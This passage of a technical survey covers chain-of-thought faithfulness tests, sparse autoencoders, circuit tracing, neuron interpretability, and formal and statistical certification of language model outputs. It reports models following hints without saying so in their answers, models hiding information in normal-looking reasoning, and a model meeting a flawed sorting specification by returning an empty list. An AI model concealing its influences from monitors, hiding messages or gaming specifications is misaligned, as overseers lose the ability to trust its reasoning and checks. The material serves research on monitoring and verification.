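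Reported faithfulness rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely. Chen and colleagues found 39 percent, while Young found 74.8 or 94.8 percent, depending on the scoring. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model behind the online service may have changed. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the wording of the hints and the scoring rule. The kind of question also matters. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent.

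Researchers must also choose which text to score. Many reasoning models write a long passage of thinking and then a shorter answer, and users may read only the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched both texts for hint-related keywords in 10,506 cases where one of the 12 models had followed a hint. The keywords appeared only in the thinking in 55.4 percent of cases, in both texts in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times without one keyword in its answers, although 93 percent of its thinking passages contained one.

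The keyword lists included common words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation". A passage of several thousand tokens could contain one of these by chance, so the true gap between thinking and answer may be smaller than measured, though it is unlikely to disappear for models like GPT-OSS-120B.

### Removing steps from the reasoning

The hint test checks whether the reasoning leaves out a known influence. Other tests check whether the answer depends on the reasoning at all. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks.

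Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. They define "necessity" as the share of deletions that change the answer, and "sufficiency" as the share of sentences that lead to the same answer when each is given to the model alone. The table shows results for labelling film reviews as positive or negative and for school mathematics.

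| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that o4-mini reasons genuinely while GPT-5.4's reasoning on reviews is decorative. The data don't fully support either conclusion. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed at random would reproduce its original answer about half the time. o4-mini did so only 1.6 percent of the time, which suggests that it often gave no usable answer to the edited text. That would also inflate its necessity score.

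The deletion test measures redundancy as well as faithfulness, so low necessity can just mean that the reasoning repeats itself. For a review that read "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences, each of which was enough for a negative label. Deleting one left four that supported the same answer. In another experiment, the necessity of Claude's reasoning rose from 3 percent on reviews with a single cue to 35 percent on reviews with conflicting cues, such as bad acting and a good story.

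Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look for dependence that the text does not disclose. For each step Ai, they identify a minimal set of earlier steps that justifies it, σ(Ai). They then calculate how much the other earlier steps still help the model to predict Ai:

I(Ai; other earlier steps | question, σ(Ai)).

This quantity, a conditional mutual information, is zero when the justifying steps account for all the information that earlier reasoning provides about Ai. Suppose "the total is 12" follows from the previous line alone, but the model becomes much less likely to write it when an unrelated remark is removed. The model then relies on a remark that is not part of the stated justification. The unfaithfulness score is hidden information of this kind as a share of all the information that the steps and the answer draw from earlier steps.

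On mathematics and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness in producing the answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with correctness. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning before it is faithful. A later section covers statistical bounds on whether an answer fits its reasoning.

### What an incomplete chain can still reveal

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that thinking text can be informative even when it is not fully faithful. Someone who monitors a model for dangerous behaviour needs text that often shows when something is wrong, not a complete account of every answer. Young's results support this. The thinking contained a keyword in about 88 percent of the cases where the model followed a hint, compared with 33 percent for the answers.

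The hint test may also be unusually hard for a chain of thought, because a model can copy a leaked answer in one step without writing anything about it. A long calculation or an elaborate plan is harder to carry out without intermediate notes. But those notes may not stay informative. Young cites experiments by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models hid information in reasoning that looked normal to human readers, and the figure of less than 2 percent from Chen and colleagues shows that training can produce a behaviour without any mention of it.

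The argument is much weaker for someone who wants to know why the model gave one particular answer. If the chain of thought discloses what decided the answer 70 percent of the time, a rejected loan applicant still can't tell whether their own explanation is among the other 30 percent.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who don't want to rely on the model's own explanations study the numbers inside the network. Early work on single neurons found that many responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

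For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is nonzero for all three, so its value alone does not identify a concept.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts. It turns the layer's numbers r into a much longer list a, whose entries are called features, and then tries to rebuild r from them:

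a = σ(W_enc·r + b_enc)
r̂ = W_dec·a + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b so that r̂ is close to r while only a few features are active. In the example, three features could each measure how far r points along one concept's direction and replace negative results with zero. The features are then 1, 0 and 0 when only the first concept is present, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 when the first two are present, which identifies the right concepts but at half their strength. The method therefore works best when few concepts are active at once.

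Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, and obtained features that people could interpret. A list of active features shows what a layer represents, but not how the model uses that information.

### Tracing one answer through the network

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, connect features into an attribution graph, a diagram of how they combine to produce one token. In their main example, a language model reads the name of an invented organisation and the start of its acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and completes it with "DAG". They trace the answer as follows:

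1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read the input to one layer and predict what the MLPs in that layer and all later layers will output.
2. Run the prompt and record the active features, about a hundred for each token.
3. Build a copy of the model for this prompt, with the features in place of the MLPs. Hold the attention weights at their recorded values and add a correction for anything the features fail to reproduce.
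4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least to the output.
6. Label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
7. Change some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Step 3 makes the connections linear, so each contribution in step 4 is a product. If feature s has activation a and its connection to feature t has weight w, s contributes a·w to t's input. For example, a "Digital" feature with activation 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 would add 2 to the input of a feature that promotes D as the first letter. A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions to it.

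The graph for "DAG" has three main paths, which start from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each activates features that promote the right letter in the right position, and these activate features that promote "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym and having already written the N.

Step 7 is necessary because the copy could reach the same answer as the original by a different route. If the graph is right, suppressing the "Digital" features should weaken the features that promote D and make "DAG" less likely. Across their prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that such interventions generally had the kind of effect expected from the graphs, with some deviations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, and changed the model's output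 by altering that circuit.

The graphs leave much of the model's computation unexplained. Without the corrections in step 3, the copy built from the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly and with less than 80 percent confidence, so this figure describes the harder predictions. With the corrections, the copy matches the original exactly, but the corrections have no explanation.

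Step 5 typically removes nine-tenths of the graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain. The graph also shows what information moves between words but not why attention moves it. For example, "National" has almost no influence in the "DAG" graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts by directing attention. Each graph explains only one token, so an answer of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs.

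### Comparing the written reasoning with the computation

Internal features offer another way to test a chain of thought. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ran five models of up to 9 billion parameters on each question twice, once with a direct answer and once after written reasoning. They kept the questions where both answers agreed and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features active in both runs just before the answer. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured the fall in the answer's probability,

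Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

Removing shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features active in only one run had almost none. But the amount of overlap was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54 percent had an above-median effect, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some features that strongly affected the answer did not correspond to anything in the written reasoning.

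This test shows that the two runs rely on common features, but not that the written reasoning produced the answer. Both runs are about to give the same answer, so some of the shared features may just represent that answer.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He et al., 2026) trains a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning from a model's internal states. The classifier uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the model's later outputs. The lens translates an internal state into the words it makes more likely. On five datasets, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful reasoning) was about 0.75 for one model and 0.74 for another. Guessing would score 0.5, and a language model that judged only the written text scored about 0.58. Internal states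 evidently contain information that a reader of the text lacks, though the classifier still gets about a quarter of cases wrong.

### Reading individual neurons

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

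Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The estimate comes from preliminary audits. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the number depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

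*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, although most of these represented related ideas.

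These findings weaken the case for training a separate model before studying a network. Arora and colleagues had already found in January that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features. But the label "John" is still ambiguous, because someone who sees that the neuron is active must look at the context to know which John the model is about to name.

### How much of the model's behaviour the neurons account for

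*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9 percent. Losses on particular tasks can be larger than this average.

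They also used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage from switching the neuron off, counting only damage that the test could have repaired. The descriptions therefore capture much, but not all, of what these neurons do when they are strongly active.

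The sparsity measurements come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, extends them to 23 models. With the rise in error again limited to 2.9 percent, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a person would have more of them to read in a larger model.

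Neurons can be useful before anyone can fully explain them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in test models.

An explanation with readable labels can still be wrong. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attribution methods, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics detected responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty. For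 the acronym circuit, one such test would be to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model and check whether the resulting graph is equally convincing.

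## Certifying the behaviour of a language model

### What changes from a classifier

An explanation of one answer gives little assurance about the next. A certificate for a language model has to cover prompts that nobody has tried or responses that the model has not yet written. Methods that work for classifiers do not carry over easily. A verifier can let every pixel of an image vary slightly, but text consists of separate tokens, with nothing halfway between "approved" and "rejected". Classifiers also choose from a short list of labels, whereas a language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than 10^165 possible responses of 32 tokens.

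Most language models also pick each token at random, using the probabilities they compute, so one prompt can lead to a harmless response on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. A useful claim about a prompt is therefore a claim about probability. If the model gives response s with probability μ(s), the chance of an acceptable response is

P = Σ μ(s)

where the sum runs over every acceptable response.

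Certifying a language model's behaviour requires a way to decide which responses are acceptable. Nobody has a complete formal definition of harmlessness, and no program can decide for every piece of code whether it is secure. Researchers therefore use a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each response. It may be a filter for forbidden strings, a trained classifier or another language model. The certificate concerns the judge's verdicts, so a harmful response that the judge accepts counts as a success.

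### Why attention loosens the bounds

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by verifying transformers that classify text instead of writing it. They use bound propagation, as for other networks, but the bounds become loose in the attention layers. A ReLU network multiplies changing values by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies changing values by each other when it compares a query with a key. Suppose that q lies between q₁ and q₂, and k between k₁ and k₂. Then

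qk ≤ k₂q + q₁k − q₁k₂
qk ≤ k₁q + q₂k − q₂k₁.

If both ranges run from 0 to 1, these bounds simplify to qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, the first bound gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.2. The second bound is tighter here, but the first is tighter whenever q is smaller than k. If a verifier kept both bounds for every product, the number of combinations would grow exponentially from layer to layer.

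An earlier verifier always used the first bound. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of the two bounds, which is valid for any weight α between 0 and 1. Its tool, BuFFeT, adjusts α for each product to improve the final bound, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slopes for ReLUs.

BuFFeT was tested on ten small transformers that label reviews as positive or negative. Each of the 1,400 tasks measured how far the list of numbers representing one word could move before the proof failed. BuFFeT did about as well as the earlier verifier on one-layer models. The distances it could prove were up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier's on six-layer models, and up to 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model.

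The softmax function, which turns scores into attention weights, causes a different problem. The weights must add up to 1, but a crude verifier that bounds each weight separately doesn't account for this. Suppose attention averages the values 1 and 2, and each score can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Using the minimum for both weights gives a lower bound of 0.12 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 = 0.36, but the true minimum is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 2 = 1.12.

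*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds this minimum exactly for any number of tokens. The method sorts the tokens by value and tries every place to divide the list, giving the lower-valued tokens their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest. For K tokens this takes K + 1 attempts, whereas trying every combination of highest and lowest scores would take 2^K. The paper proves that no method can get a tighter bound from the score ranges alone, so any improvement would have to use information about how the scores move together.

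The method was tested on a small image classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones using 16 image patches, with every pixel free to change by 0.03. It raised the share of correctly classified images with a proof from 20.3 to 77.8 percent. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 percent. In synthetic tests with smaller changes, neither this method nor an earlier one certified any of 600 cases once attention covered 32 tokens or more, and an ordinary prompt has hundreds of tokens.

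Researchers often simplify the transformers they verify. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition have two or three layers, and Kaulen and colleagues report that their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one easier to analyse. BuFFeT's test models also use a simplified normalisation. These proofs are therefore far from covering a language model with billions of parameters, even for a single token of output.

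### Regions of numbers and sets of sentences

The safeNLP benchmark is the set of small sentence classifiers in that competition. A large language model turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small network with 30 inputs classifies the embedding. The verifier examines only the small network, not the language model, and tries to prove that every point in a box of embeddings gets the same label. The small network is about a third of the size of an ACAS Xu network.

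A box of embeddings need not match a set of sentences. Suppose a chatbot has to recognise when someone asks whether it is a robot. A box around the embedding of "Are you a robot?" may leave out "Am I talking to a machine?" and include a sentence with a different meaning that should get a different label. Most points in the box don't correspond to any sentence. A larger box covers more paraphrases, but it is harder to verify and more likely to include sentences that don't belong.

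Someone with a list of 1,000 paraphrases can run the whole system on each one, so they do not need a verifier. The proof is useful for wordings that nobody listed, but a user has to compute a new wording's embedding to learn whether the proof covers it. BuFFeT's proofs have the same limitation, because they cover a synonym only if its embedding lies within the proven distance of the original word's.

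Each of these proofs shows that a classifier keeps the same label throughout a neighbourhood of one input. Checking this requires no separate judge of the output, but the label may be wrong. Sampling settings have no effect because the classifier does not generate text.

### Bounding the probability of an acceptable response

A verifier for generated text can work with the model's output probabilities instead of its internal values. In Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, the verifier takes one prompt and computes limits on P, the chance that the judge accepts the response. It keeps a list of possible texts and works as follows:

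1. Start with an empty response, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable text that is still unresolved.
3. If the text is incomplete, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. Replace the text with all its one-token extensions.
4. If the text is complete, ask the judge to accept or reject it.
5. Repeat until every unresolved text has a probability of at most a chosen tolerance ε, or until the computing budget runs out.

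The lower bound on P is the total probability of the accepted responses. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones, because every unresolved text might be acceptable.

For example, suppose someone asks a chatbot for a customer's phone number, and the judge rejects any response that contains it. The model begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.8 and with "Call" with probability 0.2. After "Sorry" it stops with probability 0.875 and otherwise continues with "but". After "Call" it always gives the number and stops. The judge accepts the complete response "Sorry", which has probability 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, and rejects the response with the number, which has probability 0.2. The text "Sorry but" has probability 0.1 and is unresolved, so P is between 0.7 and 0.8.

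These bounds are enough to reject the model if the developer requires P to be at least 0.9. They don't show whether P is at least 0.75, so the verifier would have to continue from "Sorry but".

This is a form of branch and bound, and the bounds are valid whenever the user stops. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that extending the most probable text first reaches any tolerance ε with the fewest runs of the model. Adding a token never makes a text more probable, so every method of this kind must extend all incomplete texts with probabilities above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most 500 next tokens at each step and treats the probability of the rest as unresolved.

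The guarantee holds only for the exact prompt and sampling settings tested. One of these settings, temperature, changes how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens. At temperature 0.5, the software squares the probability of each next token and rescales the results to add up to 1. The chatbot would then begin with "Sorry" about 94 percent of the time and stop there in 98 percent of those cases, so P would be between 0.92 and 0.94. The same model would now meet the requirement of 0.9. BEAVER's experiments use temperature 1, and their results do not apply to other settings.

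### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- *Privacy*: the model completes a person's email address after five examples, and the judge rejects any of 3,294 addresses from the Enron company's leaked emails.
- *Insecure code*: the model continues a C or C++ program, and the judge looks for known insecure patterns.
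- *Toxicity*: the model finishes a provocative sentence, and the judge is a trained classifier called Detoxify.

A prompt is "risky" if P is certain to be below 0.9, "safe" if P is certain to be at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise. The table gives the number of prompts in each category, in that order.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
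| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Every prompt included instructions meant to provoke a violation, so the results do not describe ordinary use. In the toxicity task, for example, the instructions told the model to prefer swear words. The judges also limit what the results mean, because they give the same verdict whether a model guessed an email address from the pattern of the examples or memorized it in training.

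BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a method that draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts and ran the model less than a quarter as often. An ordinary statistical test would be a stronger competitor. If the judge rejects 5 of 20 random responses, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that P is below 0.9. Twenty responses of 32 tokens take at most 640 runs of the model, while BEAVER averaged 538 on the toxicity task. BEAVER's main advantage over such a test is that an unlucky sample cannot produce a false certificate.

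Even so, the bounds depend on the computed probabilities, which can vary slightly between runs because of the arithmetic problems described earlier. A second analysis of Qwen3-4B with a larger budget moved as many as two prompts per category, partly because of this variation.

BEAVER is better at showing that a violation is likely than that it is rare. A "safe" prompt may still produce a violation up to 10 percent of the time, and proving a much lower rate would require resolving almost all of the probability. On insecure code, reducing the tolerance for Qwen3-4B from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126. That still left 15 percent of the probability unresolved on average, and 99 of the 300 prompts undecided. A related method by Nazeri and colleagues (2026) bounds only the chance of a violation, so it can never certify a prompt as safe.

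Longer responses are harder to certify because a model can phrase the same refusal in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, and BEAVER has to examine them separately. The experiments stopped at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 tokens, or roughly two lines of text, for the other tasks. BEAVER also needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on a model available to them only through a service that hides those probabilities.

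### Testing whether an answer fits its reasoning

BEAVER can also hold a chain of thought fixed and bound the probability of a violation in the answer that follows. Wadhwa and colleagues did this for two reasoning models, using ten prompts per task and 50 chains per prompt. They looked for chains that seemed safe but led to answers certified as risky.

| Model | Toxicity: chains that decide to refuse | Insecure code: chains whose draft passes the judge |
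|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6 of 103 led to a risky answer | 11 of 49 led to a risky answer |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 9 of 301 led to a risky answer | 80 of 164 led to a risky answer |

The toxicity figures are encouraging, but only one of the Qwen model's refusing chains had an answer certified as safe. Most of the others were open because the model could phrase its refusal in many ways.

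In the cases they inspected, Wadhwa and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the code figures than unfaithful reasoning. The draft in the chain passed because it stopped before the line where the security problem usually appears, and the answer went on to write that line. The answer completed the draft rather than contradicting it, but a person who checked only the reasoning would still miss the problem. With just ten prompts per task, the percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens elsewhere.

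Each bound is certain for its chain, but the rates across chains are estimates from a sample. With R1-Distill, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so the verdict on one chain is weak evidence about the verdict on another.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A developer usually cares about more than one prompt. The standard statistical approach is to define a distribution of prompts, draw some at random, judge the model's responses and compute a confidence interval for the rate of acceptable ones. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, introduce a programming language for writing such specifications. In one of their examples, a program tests whether a model stays safe over a conversation:

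1. Build a graph of questions that might elicit harmful responses, and connect questions with similar meanings.
2. Choose a random question, then a random neighbour, then a neighbour of that one, without repeating any.
3. Ask the model the three questions in order, including the conversation so far each time.
4. Record a success if the judge finds all three responses safe.
5. Repeat N times and compute the interval from the number of successes.

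The usual confidence interval for a success rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95 percent confidence, its lower end is the success rate at which a result at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5 percent chance. Its upper end is the rate at which a result at least as low would have the same chance. Even if all of 300 conversations were safe, the lower end would be a success rate of 98.8 percent, which is a failure rate of 1.2 percent.

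The calculation requires independent draws from an unchanging system. This assumption fails if earlier responses influence the judge or if the company updates the model during the test. The method needs only the model's responses, so it works on models of any size, including those that companies offer only as a service. The auditor can test the model with any sampling settings, but changing them requires a new test.

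Lumos can use BEAVER in place of a single random response. Wadhwa and colleagues did a similar calculation with their 300 prompts per task. For privacy, 145 were risky for Gemma-3-12B, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 42.6 to 54.1 percent and a 99 percent interval of 40.8 to 55.9 percent. So at least 42 percent of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models. The upper end of the interval is less useful because it counts open prompts as not risky.

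For Qwen3-4B, at least 45 percent of prompts have more than a 10 percent chance of causing a leak, while Chaudhary and colleagues report at least a 24 percent chance that the model reveals private email information. The two results do not conflict, because the first is a share of prompts and the second is the chance of a leak itself. A certificate is therefore hard to interpret without its exact specification.

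A certificate's usefulness also depends on the distribution of prompts. The code prompts came from a set of 4,096 that combined 32 programming tasks with generated instructions, so the certificate covers only that set, not everything users might ask. At the speed Wadhwa and colleagues measured, checking the whole set would take between five and six hours and make statistical estimates unnecessary, but deciding which prompts belong in the set is harder.

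As with the random test of loan applicants, a low failure rate does not rule out individual failures, and an attacker can look for a prompt that makes the model fail every time and share it. Chaudhary and colleagues consider such local failures inevitable and statistical certificates the strongest guarantees attainable for deployed systems.

An unreliable judge adds an error that the interval does not include. If 5 percent of responses are harmful and the judge misses a fifth of them, a very large sample will produce a narrow interval around 4 percent.

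### Model checking generated text

A model checker, the kind of program used earlier to verify drone policies, can also check how a text develops. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats each partial response to a prompt as a state and each possible next token as a transition. The user supplies a function that scores every text, for example by counting words for men and women. The checker calculates the probability that a score ever reaches some level or stays within limits at every step. This method can express more properties than a judge that sees only the complete response.

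The tool LLMChecker limits the number of states by keeping only the most probable tokens. At each step, it adds tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or until it has k of them. It assigns the remaining probability to a single final state, where the analysis stops. For the language model Gemma, three tokens were enough on average to reach α = 0.9.

The answer is exact for this reduced process but not for the full model. If 10 percent of the remaining probability goes to the final state at each step, only about 35 percent is left after ten tokens. A result of zero for biased text would not cover the other 65 percent. A user could add the missing probability to get a valid upper limit, as BEAVER does, but here the limit would be too high to be useful. Raising α or k reduces the missing probability, but the number of states grows quickly. With three tokens per step, there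 are 59,049 texts of length ten.

The result covers only one prompt. In experiments, replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym could substantially change the language model's behaviour. A different temperature changes the transition probabilities, so the user has to rebuild the model and check it again.

### Translating a transformer into an automaton

A more ambitious idea is to replace the language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler mathematical object that covers many texts at once. The automaton has a finite number of states, and each token has a table of weights for moving between them. It computes a number for a text, such as its probability, by multiplying the weights along each path through the states and adding the results. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing and combining these automata.

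Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a translation in two stages. They first rewrite attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. For a query q, with keys ki and values vi for the earlier tokens, attention computes

Σ vi·exp(q·ki) / Σ exp(q·ki).

A program can keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of this fraction and divide them at the end. However, the totals depend on the last token's query, so the program has to recompute them from the beginning whenever the text grows and the query changes.

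The second stage builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending. Each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. If all the rows are combinations of r of them, an automaton with r states can reproduce the table. If this is only approximately true, the automaton's error depends on how good the approximation is.

The automaton would cover all texts up to a chosen length instead of one prompt, and a user could check its properties without a separate judge for each response. Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to those of a known automaton. The test needs only samples, but a user would have to repeat it after any change to the sampling settings.

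The size of the table makes both the translation and the test impractical for now. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 22 billion two-token texts, and each would need its own row. The construction also covers only one attention layer, while language models have dozens of layers with other operations between them. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet tried it on a real transformer, and they argue that any method that captures a transformer's output distribution over a realistic vocabulary will face the same trade-off between accuracy and computing resources.

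## Checking a language model's output with a proof

### A producer nobody has to trust

Limits on what a language model might write are hard to compute, but for some tasks a user can check the finished text instead. A model that writes a program can also write a formal proof that the program is correct. A separate program, called a proof checker, then confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The claim has much the same form as earlier ones:

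for all x in X, ψ(x, f(x))

Here f is the program that the language model wrote, not the model itself. The program may be only 20 lines long, whereas the model may have billions of parameters, and the model can write a version that is easy to prove correct. Checking a proof is routine, even when finding it is very difficult. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model's hallucinations don't matter here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A dishonest model could describe its code misleadingly, but a sound checker would still reject any proof it gave of a false theorem.

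The proof covers only this program, so each new program needs its own proof. The method also works only where someone can state what a correct answer is, which rules out most of what people ask chatbots to write.

Researchers mainly use two kinds of proof software. In Lean and Rocq, the author supplies the steps of the proof and a small core program, the kernel, checks them. De Moura (2026) points out in *Lean* that other programs can independently check an exported Lean proof. In Dafny and Verus, which works on programs written in Rust, the author adds hints to the code and an SMT solver fills in much of the reasoning.

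### A sorting function with a missing requirement

Suppose a user wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than a later one. A model can meet this specification with a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so the requirement holds and the proof takes one line. The checker correctly accepts the proof, because the user forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

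The obvious repairs leave gaps too:

| Requirements | Input | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| In order | 3, 1, 2 | empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 3, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, no value added or lost | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | any | none |

To meet the last specification, the model might submit insertion sort, which sorts everything after the first number and then inserts that number in its place. The proof starts with the empty list, which the function returns unchanged. Suppose the function is correct for every list of n numbers. Given n + 1 numbers, it correctly sorts the last n and puts the first one just before the earliest number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The result is in order and contains each number as many times as the input does, so the function is also correct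 for n + 1 numbers and, by induction, for lists of every length.

Even the last specification doesn't limit how long the function can take. A function that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would satisfy it, although a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10^18 orders.

### From small functions to working software

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models could write code and a proof that the code meets a given specification. It collected 12,504 specifications, most of them for a single function. A program searched each answer for tricks, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which leaves a gap in a proof, and then ran the checker. If the answer failed either test, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all.

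In September 2025, the success rates were 82.2 percent in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. The gap partly reflects how much of the proof each tool finds by itself, and the sets of tasks also differ. The best rate on an easier task, proving existing Dafny programs correct, had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

These scores are only as reliable as the specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of them and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks that the larger benchmark also draws on. They judged the reference specification arguably wrong in 80 of the tasks, although CLEVER's creators had accepted all of them.

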